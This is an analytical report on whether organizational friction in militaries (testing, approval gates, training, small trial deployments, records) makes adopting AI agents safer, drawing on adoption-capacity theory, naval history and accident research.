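# Does Organizational Friction Slow Risky Military AI, and What Happens Without It?

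## How do militaries take up new technology, and what slows them down?

Armed forces rarely put a new technology into service as soon as it works. They first have to fund it, test it, approve it, write manuals and train people, and somebody usually objects along the way. Political scientists and historians have studied this slowness for decades, mostly to explain why some states gain power from new weapons and others don't. If the slow steps also catch dangerous mistakes, adopting artificial intelligence (AI) without them could do more harm than earlier technologies did.

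A safety system for the American F-16 fighter took nearly three decades to go from early engineering work to installation. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System is software that takes over the controls and pulls the aircraft up when a pilot, often disoriented, is about to fly into the ground. Engineers had been working on the idea since the mid-1980s, and the Air Force and NASA first demonstrated it in 1998, according to FlightGlobal. By the time the Air Force was preparing to install it, such crashes had destroyed 87 F-16s and killed 69 people, by Air & Space Forces Magazine's count. Installation on the F-16 fleet began in September 2014. Within four months the system had saved two pilots, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported, while two others died in the last two months of that year in crashes of the kind it prevents. The Air Force Research Laboratory, in *Automatic Ground Collision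 Avoidance*, credits it with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since.

Some of those sixteen years went into improving the system. The 1998 software had bugs, and Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* describes adjustments from 2010 onwards that widened the protection and reduced needless interventions. Some of the delay came from pilots' reluctance to hand their aircraft to a computer. These two causes are hard to separate, because pilots have good reason to distrust a system that still takes control when nothing is wrong.

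### The terms

Organizational friction is everything inside an institution that makes adopting a new tool slow or costly, including approvals, testing, training, doctrine, budgets and habit. The word "friction" has an older military meaning from the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz, who used it in *On War* (1832) for the small mishaps, such as rain, exhaustion or a lost messenger, that make simple things difficult in battle. Organizational friction instead occurs mostly in offices, classrooms and test ranges, often in peacetime, and people create much of it on purpose.

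Adoption means that an organization takes a technology into regular use, beyond inventing or buying it. The Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon, has said that the Pentagon "does not have an innovation problem; it has an innovation adoption problem" (quoted by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University). Diffusion is the spread of a technology or practice within one organization, or from one organization or state to others. Doctrine is a military's agreed written guidance on how its forces fight and use their equipment. Testing and evaluation are the trials, before and during use, that establish whether a system works and is safe enough.

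An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task through many steps, using software tools, with little or no human input at each step. It might read a network's logs, write a program, run it, check the result and try again. A cyber operation uses computer networks to spy on, disrupt or defend computer systems. Discussions of friction should consider the two together because an agent can start work on a network without anyone building a new ship or aircraft, although cyber operations have their own organizational requirements.

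This report distinguishes screening, which is friction that stops or corrects unsafe deployments, from plain delay, which postpones safe and unsafe deployments alike while nobody learns anything. The software fixes at Edwards were screening, whereas a funding request that sits unread for a year is plain delay. The two can't be told apart by how much time they add.

### Resistance from the inside

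The historian Elting Morison (1950) describes friction in the adoption of a new method of naval gunnery. Before 1898, a gunner at sea set his gun for the range, waited for the ship's roll to carry his sights across the target, and fired a little early to allow for his reaction time. Percy Scott, a British captain, was watching his crews shoot badly in heavy weather when he noticed one man doing better than the rest. Without realizing it, the man was working his elevating gear back and forth to cancel part of the roll. Scott then adapted guns, gear and telescopes that had been on ships for years. He changed the gearing so that every gunner could do the same, remounted the telescopic sight so that it no longer recoiled into the gunner's eye, and rigged up a moving practice target.

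American naval gunnery improved greatly in six years. In 1899 five ships fired for five minutes each at an old lightship 1,600 yards away and hit its sails twice. In 1905 one gunner hit a 75-by-25-foot target 15 times in a minute at the same range.

William Sims, a junior American officer, learned continuous aiming from Scott in 1900 and sent Washington 13 reports about it over two years. At first nobody answered; clerks filed the reports, and cockroaches ate some of them. Sims then adopted a ruder tone and copied his reports to other officers, which got him a reply from the Bureau of Ordnance. The bureau's chief wrote that American equipment was as good as British equipment, so any fault must lie in how ships' officers trained their men. He also wrote that continuous aiming was impossible, because the bureau had found that five men could not work the gear of a six-inch gun fast enough to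 follow a ship's roll. But the bureau had run the test on dry land at the Washington Navy Yard, where the gun had none of the momentum that helps a gunner at sea. When Sims persisted, his superiors called him a crack-brain egotist and a falsifier of evidence. He eventually wrote to President Theodore Roosevelt and became the Navy's inspector of target practice.

In the Navy Yard experiment, the responsible office ran a technical trial and published the result, as a careful organization should before it changes its equipment. The result was wrong, and it supported the view the office already favoured. A testing step is therefore weak evidence that organizational friction is separating good changes from bad ones.

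According to a review in the Naval War College Review, William McBride argues that senior US Navy leaders resisted technologies that threatened the current capital ship because these would shift power to people with other skills. Ding and Dafoe, in *Engines of power* (2023), report that the Navy could have begun using radio in 1899 but took 15 years to integrate it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority aboard ship. But Timothy Wolters, in his dissertation *Managing a Sea of Information*, disputes the picture of a conservative officer corps that could not see radio's uses. The historian Barton Hacker, quoted by the Navy Department Library, thinks the Second World War was a turning point, after which military authorities came to welcome new weapons and even promote them. Friction since 1945 probably owes less to dislike of machines than the gunnery story suggests,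 and more to budgets and procedure.

Scholars also disagree about what overcomes the resistance. Barry Posen, in *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), argued that armed forces left alone tend to stagnate, and that they change when civilian leaders become alarmed by a foreign threat and intervene, often advised by a maverick officer. Stephen Rosen, in *Winning the Next War* (1991), doubted that outsiders and mavericks achieve much. He argued that peacetime reform succeeds when respected senior officers back a new way of fighting and open a path to promotion for younger officers who specialize in it, so reform moves about as fast as those officers rise through the ranks. Posen credited ministers with pushing the Royal Air Force towards fighter defence before 1940, while Rosen gave more weight to air force officers who had worked on the problem since the First World War. Sims's experience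 partly supports both accounts, since he needed a president to get his post and then ran the reform from inside the Navy.

If Posen is right, a determined president or minister can remove much of the friction. Rosen's view implies that an order from the top will change what a military buys well before it changes how officers work, so much of the friction will remain after the order is given.

### Adoption-capacity theory

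In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, shifted attention from who wants change to who can manage it. He calls his account adoption-capacity theory. Adoption capacity is the ability of a state or group to find the money and make the organizational changes that an innovation requires.

Horowitz's argument begins with a major military innovation, which he defines as a large change in how leading militaries fight, not just a new device. At some point a first user shows the world what the innovation can do, as the United States did with the atomic bomb at Hiroshima. Other states must then respond, and a *Book Review* in the Yale Review of International Studies lists their options: try to adopt or counter the innovation, align with or against the state that has it, or become neutral. A state's choice, and the success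 of any attempt to adopt the innovation, depend heavily on two quantities.

The simpler of these is financial intensity, meaning how much an innovation costs to adopt and how much of that cost is specific to military use. It rises with the price per unit and falls when there is a civilian market, because commercial firms then pay part of the cost. The other is organizational capital, an institution's ability to change its structure, training and ways of working, which Horowitz describes as a "virtual stockpile of change assets." A state that lacks either the money or the organizational capital an innovation requires may buy the hardware and still fail to adopt the innovation.

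Organizational capital is hard to observe, and inferring it from successful adoption would make the theory circular, so Horowitz looks for signs of it from before the innovation appears. He uses an organization's internal documents to see how narrowly it defines its main task. In Vietnam, for example, the US Army had come to treat overwhelming firepower as its task rather than as one means among several, and it found counterinsurgency hard to learn. He also looks at how much the organization spends on experiments and at its age, reasoning that old institutions build up layers of decision-makers whose standing depends on current methods and who can block change. He measures a national military's age by the years since the last change of regime or the last major war it lost. He judges how much organizational capital an innovation requires by examining the first organization to implement it.

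Combining the two quantities gives four predictions. Expensive innovations that fit existing routines help the rich get richer, as Horowitz put it in a 2010 interview, CNAS's *Special Abu Muqawama Q&A*. Cheap innovations that require major reorganization threaten the leading militaries, because the routines that made them strong now hold them back. When an innovation is both expensive and disruptive, few militaries follow and the first mover keeps its lead for a long time. When it is neither, it should spread quickly, and no military should stay ahead for long.

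| Innovation | Cost | Organizational change | Who should adopt | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier warfare | High | High | Very few states | The United States kept its lead, and most other states turned to submarines and anti-ship missiles |
| Nuclear weapons | High | Low | Rich states, then others as costs fall | A small group of states built them, and many capable states relied on American protection |
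| Suicide terrorism | Low | High | New groups ahead of established ones | Hezbollah, Hamas and al-Qaeda adopted it, while the Provisional IRA and ETA did not |

Aircraft carriers are the best example for the theory. Britain invented the carrier in 1918, but the Royal Navy was the world's best at fighting with battleships and saw carriers as a way to launch spotter planes for the battleships. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in the battleship and turned the carrier into a mobile airfield. Even after navies understood how to use carriers this way, copying them was hard. The Soviet Union tried for decades and failed. Thousands of people have to learn to work together to launch and recover aircraft, run the ship and coordinate with the rest of the fleet, and a state can't get that skill just by buying a ship.

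Nuclear weapons, by contrast, take enormous resources to build, but even a crude bomb is very powerful, and a state need not rebuild its army around it. According to Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Horowitz expected the cost to fall over time as knowledge spread, which would allow new states to build nuclear weapons.

Suicide terrorism requires little money but difficult organizational changes. Horowitz, in *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations* (2010), cites an estimate of $150 for a bomb, but a group must also recruit and train differently and accept the loss of its own members. Even al-Qaeda, which had money and committed followers, sent people to learn from Hezbollah in the 1990s before it bombed two American embassies in East Africa. Using data on 233 terrorist groups, Horowitz estimated that religiously motivated groups had a 50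 to 60 percent chance of adopting suicide terrorism in their first five years, falling to 27 percent by year fifteen and 15 percent by year twenty-two. Among other groups the chance was low at every age, and its decline with age was not statistically significant. He infers that groups passed on the know-how through religious networks, and that older groups struggled to use it.

If Horowitz is right, young organizations with little to unlearn adopt new technology fastest. This seems to have happened at sea before the First World War, when the dreadnought battleship made existing fleets obsolete and Germany gained on Britain partly because it had no large old fleet to abandon. The pattern is a problem for safety because friction slows the more careful actors most. It weighs most on big established militaries, which are likely to have test ranges, lawyers and inspectors that new units and armed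 groups may lack.

None of the four cases in Horowitz's book is both cheap and organizationally easy. He rates the remaining case, the battleship, as middling on both counts. AI agents would be cheap and organizationally easy if they turn out to need as little preparation as their promoters hope. The theory makes a prediction for such technologies, but the book has no case that tests it.

### How well does the theory hold up?

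The statistical part is the weakest. Gilli and Gilli, in *The spread of military innovations* (2014), reanalyzed the data on suicide terrorism and found that it no longer supported the theory. One of their objections is that Horowitz measured a group's age by subtracting its founding year from 2006, even if the group no longer existed by then. A group that formed in 1983 and collapsed a year later therefore counts as 23 years old. The measure really reflects when a group was founded, and 18 of the 41 adopters in the data formed after the attacks of September 11, 2001. By then every militant group knew about the tactic, and some may have formed in order to use it.

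Gilli and Gilli, in *Authors' Response to Michael C. Horowitz* (2015), also object that Horowitz treats every group that did not adopt suicide attacks as unable to, when some may have had less reason to. They argue that groups turn to suicide attacks when the enemy is too strong to hit by ordinary means, which they measure roughly by the number of armoured vehicles per hundred soldiers in the enemy's army. When they added this measure to the statistical models, his theory's key variable fell short of the usual 5 percent threshold for significance in seven of nine.

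Horowitz replied that what matters is whether a group formed before or after the tactic's debut in the early 1980s, and that suicide bombers mostly attack static targets such as police stations, so a count of armoured vehicles is a poor guide to their motives. The point about vehicles is fair, and Gilli and Gilli admit that the measure is imperfect. The point about timing weakens his case, because if the founding date is what matters, the result could reflect the conditions in which a group formed as easily as a rigid bureaucracy. It seems best to put little weight on the age statistics and more on the carrier history, where historians can observe the organizational trouble directly. Gilli and Gilli do not reject the broader idea that organizations can slow adoption, and in separate work they found that organizational obstacles slowed the spread of drone warfare.

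The *Book Review* argues that Horowitz never properly defines organizational capital, so his argument falls into the circularity he wanted to avoid, in which a state's success at adopting a technology serves as proof that it had the capacity to do so. An organization's age could instead be a sign that it adapts well, since that may be why it has survived. North Korea also built nuclear weapons with one of the poorest economies in the world, so a state that wants a technology badly enough can sometimes get it even when it seems beyond the state's means. Horowitz answers that he describes what states are able to do and leaves the question of what they want to others. That is reasonable, but it limits what anyone can forecast from capacity alone.

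### From carriers to AI

Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, applied the theory to AI with some adjustments. He argued that AI is an enabler, closer to electricity or the combustion engine than to a missile, and that at that time no military had used it in a way that counted as a military innovation. That made it impossible to give AI a single place in the scheme, and the amount of friction depends on what a military uses AI for.

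To Horowitz, Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to label drone video automatically, looked easy to adopt because it speeds up work that analysts already do and doesn't change high-status jobs. Software that helps run a battle looked harder. It would need new specialists, different recruiting and different promotion rules, a point on which he cites Rosen, and it might lower the standing of the people who now lead. He gives the X-47B, an experimental drone that could take off from and land on a carrier autonomously, as an example of what happens when a technology threatens that standing. The US Navy declined to develop it into an armed aircraft and spent the money on a refuelling drone that supports crewed jets.

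Horowitz thought the speed at which AI would spread between states depended on whether the most useful systems were commercial or purely military, and he did not predict which they would be. Training an advanced system takes a lot of computing power, but running a trained one takes far less, and software is easy to copy. If militaries mostly adapt commercial AI, many countries can follow quickly and no country keeps a lead for long. If the important systems have no civilian counterpart, as might be true of software that coordinates a whole battle, they will be harder to copy and the early adopter will gain more.

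Ding and Dafoe think others overestimate how easily commercial AI will spread. They start from the economics of general-purpose technologies, such as steam power, electricity and the computer. These keep improving for decades, find uses almost everywhere, and pay off fully only after people have changed many other things around them. To benefit, a military needs not only the device but also electricians or programmers and an industry that can supply it, and most of those are in civilian life.

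To test this, they compared Britain and Russia around the First World War on two technologies, electricity and the submarine. Using the same countries for both helps rule out general explanations. If poverty or hidebound officers had been Russia's trouble, it should have fallen behind on both technologies. It roughly kept up in submarines, with 18 diesel-electric boats before the war and some designs as good as any abroad, but it fell behind in electricity. At the battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had 25 telephones, and the Germans read Russian marching orders and captured about 100,000 Russian soldiers. Even the leading militaries took a long time to adopt electrical technology. The British fleet had wireless telegraphy in 1900 but only a patchy global network by 1914, and the German air force did not have a complete set of radio equipment until 1938.

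Two countries and two technologies are a thin basis for a general law, and Ding and Dafoe acknowledge that AI differs from electricity in important ways, including its autonomy. Unlike electrical equipment, an AI agent can also do some of the skilled work that would otherwise hold adoption back. Still, their account shows that slow adoption is not necessarily a sign of caution. Before the First World War, the US Army paid an electrician-sergeant about $40 a month, while a civilian with similar skills earned about $100. An army that cannot keep its electricians will electrify slowly even if no one in it is being cautious. Much of the lag Ding and Dafoe describe comes from outside the military, so it is not organizational friction, let alone screening.

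Horowitz left several matters for later research, including autonomous weapons, human control and the effect of AI on crises between nuclear powers. He also covered only narrow AI, meaning systems built for one constrained task, whereas an AI agent can move between many tasks. He wrote in passing that operators will use narrow AI only if it is at least as effective or reliable as what they already have. That is a large assumption about safety, because it relies on users to screen out unreliable systems themselves.

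### The safety hypothesis

Nearly everyone in this literature regards slowness as a military handicap. Horowitz worried that the United States would repeat the Royal Navy's experience with carriers, and the Defense Innovation Board meant "adoption problem" as a criticism. Occasionally a writer worries about haste instead. The National Interest's *Naval History's Hidden Lesson* describes how the naval engineer Harold Bowen kept pressing for high-pressure steam engines in new American warships before the fleet had reported on the ones already at sea. But none of the theories above tries to explain accidents, so treating organizational friction as a safety measure extends this work and needs its own evidence.

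The hypothesis has two parts. The first is that organizational friction reduces how often military AI causes serious unintended harm, because a substantial share of the friction is screening. The second is that friction prevents more harm than the delay causes. Someone could accept the first part and reject the second. That would be a sensible position on the F-16 system, because the trials improved the software but people died as a result of the delay.

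Failures should be measured per deployment or per hour of use, because a military that fields fewer systems will have fewer accidents with them whether or not anyone checked them. If friction screens for faults, systems that went through more of it should fail less often in service than similar systems that went through less. There should also be records of faults that testers found and fixed, or of projects that somebody stopped for a stated reason. Where training is part of the friction, trained operators should be less prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that should raise doubt. When leaders waive the usual steps, or when a technology arrives in a form that avoids them, both the number of deployments and the failure rate should rise.

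Comparing how often heavily and lightly tested systems fail can mislead. Organizations tend to check dangerous systems more heavily than harmless ones, so a simple count might show the most heavily tested systems failing most often. Only a comparison between systems of similar risk would be informative. It should also include losses caused by delay, because a defensive tool that arrives late can leave people exposed to an attack it would have stopped.

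The hypothesis would be weaker if failure rates were the same with and without the slow steps, or if most serious faults appeared only in use, after every approval had been given. It would also be weaker if the checks resembled the one at the Washington Navy Yard, where the office ran a trial and wrote up the result but learned nothing about how the gun would behave at sea.

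## How could friction make a deployment safer?

Delay can make a tool safer only if somebody uses the time to change the tool, stop it or learn to use it better. Friction might make that happen in seven ways. Testers can find faults during the delay. An official can refuse the tool, or several officials may each have to agree to it. Users can decline to use it, and training can teach them where it fails. A small first deployment can limit any damage, and records can show who decided what.

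### Waiting while testers look for faults

An example with invented numbers shows how testing time can make a tool safer. Suppose a tool arrives with 10 serious faults. In each month of testing, testers find each remaining fault with probability 0.2, and engineers fix every fault found. On average, 10 × 0.8^t faults remain after t months, which is 8 after one month, 2.6 after six and 0.7 after twelve. All 10 remain if the tool instead spends that year waiting for a signature, with no testing.

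Waiting also does harm, because people keep using whatever the tool was meant to replace. Suppose each fault that reaches service does 1 unit of harm and each month of waiting does 0.5. After t months, one more month of testing prevents 2 × 0.8^t units of harm, which falls to 0.5 at about 6.2 months. The seventh month of testing prevents about 0.52 units, slightly more than the wait causes, but the eighth prevents only about 0.42, so testing beyond seven months does more harm than it prevents.

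If the supplier instead replaces the tool every month with a version that has 10 new faults, testers get only one month with each version, so the number of faults never falls below 8. The table shows the combined harm from the remaining faults and from waiting.

| Months before release | Tested, same version throughout | Waiting in a queue | Tested, new version every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
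| 1 | 8.5 | 10.5 | 8.5 |
| 7 | 5.6 | 13.5 | 11.5 |
| 12 | 6.7 | 16.0 | 14.0 |

A military that has to take each new version should test it for one month and then release it. Freezing one version and testing it for seven months would be better, if that version is still worth having by then. Real updates keep much of the previous version, so complete replacement is an extreme case. But repairs can introduce new faults. *How Complex Systems Fail*, a list of short propositions about accidents, gives efforts to eradicate failures as one reason a system's hidden faults keep changing.

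The model also overestimates what testing can find, because it assumes that testers could find any fault, which they couldn't in a trial like the Washington Navy Yard's. If three of the 10 faults appear only in conditions that the test range can't reproduce, at least three will remain after testing, and further testing stops being worthwhile after about 4.6 months instead of 6.2. Somebody has to use the tool in the field to find those three.

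Economists who study the timing of adoption reach different answers largely because they assume different kinds of learning. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, separate learning by doing, in which scaling up a technology reveals its effects, from learning by waiting, in which knowledge arrives as time passes. Learning by doing risks committing irreversibly to something dangerous, while waiting delays the gains. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, argues that if regulators learn about AI's harms only from real use, faster adoption is generally better because it reveals the harms sooner. His case is stronger when people can reverse the adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, favour gradual adoption when society can learn about the risks over time. These are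 models of civilian economies. Gans's argument for speed applies better to military software that drafts reports than to weapons, because nobody can reverse a missile strike on the wrong ship.

A military can also learn from other users while it waits to deploy a system. If thousands of companies already run the same commercial AI agent and publish the faults they find, a year's delay could make the deployment safer. But the delay only helps if someone reads those reports and makes sure the corrected version goes into service.

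### Officials who can refuse

A gate is a point that a tool can't pass until an official approves it. A gate can screen out risky tools only if the official has evidence about the particular tool, enough knowledge to judge it, and the freedom to refuse without wrecking a career. Legal power alone isn't enough. In *Accidents, Normal*, the sociologist Charles Perrow describes a Union Carbide chemical plant in West Virginia that federal safety inspectors declared very safe shortly before it leaked toxic gas. After the leak, the inspectors returned, decided it had been an accident waiting to happen, and fined the company. Perrow uses the case to warn about hindsight, but it also gives reason to doubt that inspections reliably catch hazards.

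Gates can also mistakenly stop good tools. Heimann (1993), who studied NASA before and after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, proposed a theory of organizational reliability that counts both wrong approvals and wrong refusals. A long list of refusals therefore proves only that an office can refuse tools. Finding out whether it refuses the right ones would require checking what happened to similar tools elsewhere.

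Because a single review can fail, many organizations add more. The political scientist Martin Landau made the best-known case for this kind of overlap, arguing that each added backup multiplies reliability. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable* (2022) applies his argument to weapons buying. If each of three reviewers misses a dangerous tool one time in five, and their mistakes are unrelated, all three miss it only 0.8 percent of the time.

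Reviewers' mistakes are often related, though. Three people who read the same flawed test report will tend to make the same mistake, which pushes the chance that all three miss a dangerous tool back towards 20 percent. Each may also take less care because the others are checking too. If each now misses a dangerous tool three times in five, all three miss it 22 percent of the time, which is slightly worse than one careful reviewer's 20 percent. *Redundancy and Reliability*, a formal paper, shows that this kind of free-riding can make a system with more backups less reliable. Requiring more approvals also blocks more good tools. If each reviewer wrongly refuses one good tool in ten, the three together refuse 27 percent of them.

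After the September 11 attacks, experts called for more armed guards at American nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan described three ways in which more guards could mean less security. In a common-mode error, a single fault defeats every layer at once, as a guard secretly working for the attackers might. In social shirking, each guard leaves the work to the others. In overcompensation, people take bigger risks because they feel protected. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated a simple security system with a growing number of guards, and the results supported two of the three. Sagan also pointed out that leaders want to be seen acting after a disaster, and that hiring guards is visible; requiring another signature on a form is visible in the same way.

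### Users who refuse and users who learn

Users who distrust a tool can keep it out of service even after every office has approved it. Their refusal improves safety only if their distrust reflects real faults in the tool and doing without it is safe.

Aircraft carriers show why the second condition matters. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck may call off a landing. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) notes that this authority can only move the system towards a safe state, because an aircraft that goes round again over an empty sea is in little danger. At a busy airport, a pilot who breaks off a landing can end up close to another aircraft taking off from a crossing runway, and there have been near misses of this kind. An intelligence analyst who ignores an AI summary and reads the original documents likewise creates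 little danger, but switching off an automated network defence in the middle of an attack may create a new one.

Users also need a chance to refuse. A gunner can choose not to use a new sight, but an AI agent may take hundreds of steps between one human decision and the next, leaving its users fewer chances to object. Automation bias makes them even less likely to refuse, since they may trust a tool more than they should because it writes fluently.

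Training depends on somebody knowing how the tool fails. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the operators cut back the emergency cooling water, and more than half of the reactor core melted. Investigators blamed the operators, but Perrow points out that they were following their training. The instruments gave correct but misleading readings, and the designers had never imagined that pockets of steam could produce them. Someone who arrived about two hours into the accident worked out what was happening. The training had made the operators worse at handling a failure that it didn't cover. If a tool changes every month, the training may also cover the weak points of a version that no one uses any more.

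### Small deployments and thousands of copies

If ten units out of a thousand try a tool first, a fault that shows up among them does about a hundredth of the harm it would have done across the whole force. This holds even for faults nobody thought to test for, which is the main advantage over longer testing at a range. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) similarly prefers small experiments to a pause in AI development because people can discover harms while they can still limit them.

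A trial has to be able to end in withdrawal. If a commander has already promised the tool to every unit, the trial only starts the deployment early. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose that a regulator first choose between immediate release and a restricted trial, called a sandbox, and then use the trial's results to decide whether to release the system or withdraw it. In their model, this policy produces the best outcome for society, while a tax on expected harm does not, partly because the regulator can't observe what developers expect. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) supports a related policy, in which regulators cap the scale of a new technology and adjust the cap as they learn.

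The trial also has to limit the damage the AI can do. An AI agent installed only on one office's computers can still do damage elsewhere if it holds passwords for the whole network. Small trials are also likely to miss rare faults. A fault that appears on average once in 10,000 hours of use has about a one in ten chance of appearing in a trial of ten copies that each run for 100 hours. A thousand copies would reach 10,000 hours in one ten-hour working day, long enough for the fault to appear once on average.

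Copying one tool across many units can also make them all fail at once. If a thousand units each use a different tool, and each tool fails on one day in a hundred, about ten fail on an ordinary day and the others can cover for them. If all thousand units run copies of one tool, and the same conditions trigger its fault everywhere, they all fail together on one day in a hundred. The average is still ten failures a day, but an organization that copes easily with ten may not cope at all with a thousand. An enemy who discovers the fault can also choose when to trigger it.

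Whether a tool with many copies needs longer testing depends on how much the copies also raise the loss from waiting. In the model above, a thousand copies raise the harm from each fault from 1 to 1,000. If the loss from waiting also grows a thousandfold, because a thousand units are going without the tool, testing is still worthwhile for only about 6.2 months. If that loss stays at 0.5, testing is worthwhile for about 37 months. Most real cases probably fall somewhere between, and the case for more testing gets stronger as simultaneous failures become more damaging than scattered ones. One safety advantage of copies over people is that a single correction can repair all of them, though a single bad update can also break them all.

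### Records of who decided

Signed approvals and incident logs might make officials more careful, because they know they may have to answer for their decisions. After an accident, these records also let investigators find out what went wrong and correct it before another one happens. But records can do little to prevent the first accident unless fear of blame changes what officials approve.

Fear of blame can also make records unreliable. Sagan argues in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, his debate with the political scientist Kenneth Waltz, that leaders have good reason to blame low-level operators, because doing so clears the leaders and firing an operator usually costs less than changing a dangerous procedure. Operators know this and avoid reporting incidents. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana rigged their nuclear missiles so that they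 could launch them without outside authorization. According to Sagan, somebody altered the evidence in the investigation that followed so that higher authorities would not find out.

Perrow adds that investigators who find conditions A and B at the scene of an accident tend to blame them, and nobody checks the plants that had both conditions and no accident. Readers can therefore draw the wrong lesson from a file of incident reports even if every report is truthful. A useful record would also cover the deployments where nothing went wrong.

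### Normal accidents and high reliability

Perrow developed his theory of normal accidents after Three Mile Island. He argues that systems with two features will eventually have serious accidents however hard people try to prevent them. Interactive complexity means parts affect one another in ways designers and operators can't foresee. Tight coupling means one step follows another quickly and in a fixed order, with little slack, so a failure spreads before anyone understands it. Three Mile Island involved four failures. Three had happened before, the fourth was in a newly installed safety device, and the operators could have handled any of them separately.

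If Perrow is right, testing each part of a complex system won't reveal its worst failures. Precautions can even cause them. *Normal Accidents* cites Chernobyl, where tests of a new safety system helped bring on the meltdown. He recommends abandoning the most dangerous systems, shrinking them, or redesigning them with simpler interactions and looser coupling.

Looser coupling is relevant to friction because it lets people wait while the system is running. If someone must approve a software change before it spreads from one network to the next, they have time to notice that the first network has gone wrong. This pause can protect even if testers learned nothing beforehand. A year in a procurement queue doesn't provide that time, since the agent may run just as fast once it comes out.

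Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues were more hopeful. They studied organizations that did dangerous work with very few accidents, including two American aircraft carriers and the air traffic control system, and called them high-reliability organizations. *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists the features that Sagan drew from this research, including leaders who put safety first, backups, constant training, learning from near misses, and authority for the people closest to the problem. On a carrier, at least three people control the setting of the gear that catches a landing aircraft. Approval paperwork is not among the features. These researchers thought bureaucratic rules could stifle the expertise of front-line workers, who sometimes have to work around a foolish rule to keep things safe. Their work supports training and attentive users much more than it supports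 friction in general.

Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using accidents and near misses in the American nuclear weapons system. He expected the hopeful theory to do well, since the military had money, discipline and strong reasons to be careful, but the record fitted Perrow's theory better. He added politics to Perrow's account. People in an organization want safety, but they also want bigger budgets, promotions and control of their own affairs, and they sometimes add backups for those other reasons.

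Sagan's example is a bomber patrol over Thule, in Greenland, where the United States had a radar station to warn of Soviet missiles. If the station went silent, commanders couldn't know whether the link had broken or a bomb had destroyed the station. The air defence command installed sensors to detect a nuclear explosion. The Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, wanted its own source of warning, so it also kept a B-52 armed with hydrogen bombs circling overhead to confirm any attack. Sagan found that nobody in the Pentagon or the bomber command had considered that the B-52 might crash and its bombs explode, which would have looked exactly like a Soviet attack on the station.

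But the patrol did work at least once. In November 1961 every line to the warning station failed together, because the supposedly separate routes all ran through one relay station in Colorado where a motor had overheated. Bomber crews across the United States started their engines. The B-52 near Thule then radioed the radar station and reported that there had been no attack. The backup lines had failed through the kind of shared fault that Sagan warns about, but the patrol, a backup he criticizes, caught the mistake.

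The evidence as a whole is ambiguous in the same way. Leveson and colleagues observe that readers can take Sagan's near misses as proof of luck or of strong defences, and that no nuclear weapon has ever gone off by accident. Sagan wrote, in a passage quoted in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, that the military "performed with more success than we should have reasonably expected." We can't tell from near misses how much of that success came from checking, because nobody can observe the same arsenal without the checks.

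Leveson and colleagues think both schools define their terms too loosely and the risk depends on how engineers design a particular system. They argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately loosened the coupling by dividing the sky into sectors and keeping aircraft far apart. They also object that the high-reliability researchers picked unusual cases. The people in those organizations knew nearly everything about their equipment, the equipment changed slowly, and the researchers watched the carriers in peacetime, when a captain could cancel flying in bad weather with few consequences.

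Their most useful point for software is that a backup helps with random failures, such as a broken part or a sailor's lapse in attention, but not with a flawed design. The Mars Polar Lander crashed although every part worked as specified. Its legs sent a normal burst of false signals as they unfolded, and the software treated these as a landing and shut off the engines. A second computer running the same program would have done the same. Likewise, an AI agent that checks the work of another copy of itself will probably miss many of the same mistakes.

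AI agents resemble Perrow's plants more than La Porte's carriers, since their makers can't fully predict what they will do, new versions arrive often, and they act quickly through connected software. That favours small deployments that can be withdrawn and pauses that stop failures from spreading, because both limit harm from unforeseen faults. Testing can make a deployment safer if the version stays unchanged for long enough and the trials resemble real use. One reviewer with separate evidence and real power to refuse approval probably protects more than several people signing the same report. Refusal by users helps where stopping is safe, training helps with failures that are already understood, and records mainly help the next deployment.

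Queues, unread funding requests and signatures added for show keep a dangerous tool out of service for as long as they last, which is a benefit if the tool would have done more harm than good. But they cannot fix the tool's faults, so it is no less likely to fail once it is in use.

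## What does history show about moving fast and moving slowly?

Militaries have often cut short the steps that slow adoption, so history provides some evidence, though mixed, about whether those steps protect anyone. The British army lost battles in North Africa with a tank doctrine that had done badly in the army's own exercises, while American troops in Iraq died during the years they waited for better-protected vehicles.

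Until recently, scholars of military innovation mostly studied changes that worked. Stephen Rosen looked hard for clear cases of bad innovation in the American military and reported finding none. The mistakes he found were all failures to innovate. If he was right, organizational friction has harmed the United States much more than it has protected it.

### British tanks between the wars

Kendrick Kuo, a political scientist at George Mason University, disagrees, arguing in *The Promise and Surprising Peril of Military Innovation* (2021) that an innovation can leave a military weaker than before. A new way of fighting takes money and people, often from an old one, so the change helps only if it adds more fighting power than the military gives up. Kuo published the theory in *International Security* in 2022 as "Dangerous Changes", and George Mason University's *When a Military Innovates, Is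 It Always an Improvement?* (2025) describes the book he is now writing on it.

Kuo thinks military innovation is most likely to go wrong when a service's commitments grow while its resources shrink, which he calls a wicked mismatch. Politicians don't want to abandon commitments or pay for a bigger force, and innovation seems to spare them from doing either. Officers doubt that they can carry out their missions and worry about their service's future, so they start listening to radical proposals to replace what they have. They give weak evidence too much credit and adopt the new method before anyone has answered plausible objections. If only the commitments grow, or only the resources shrink, Kuo expects less desperation and more rounds of testing.

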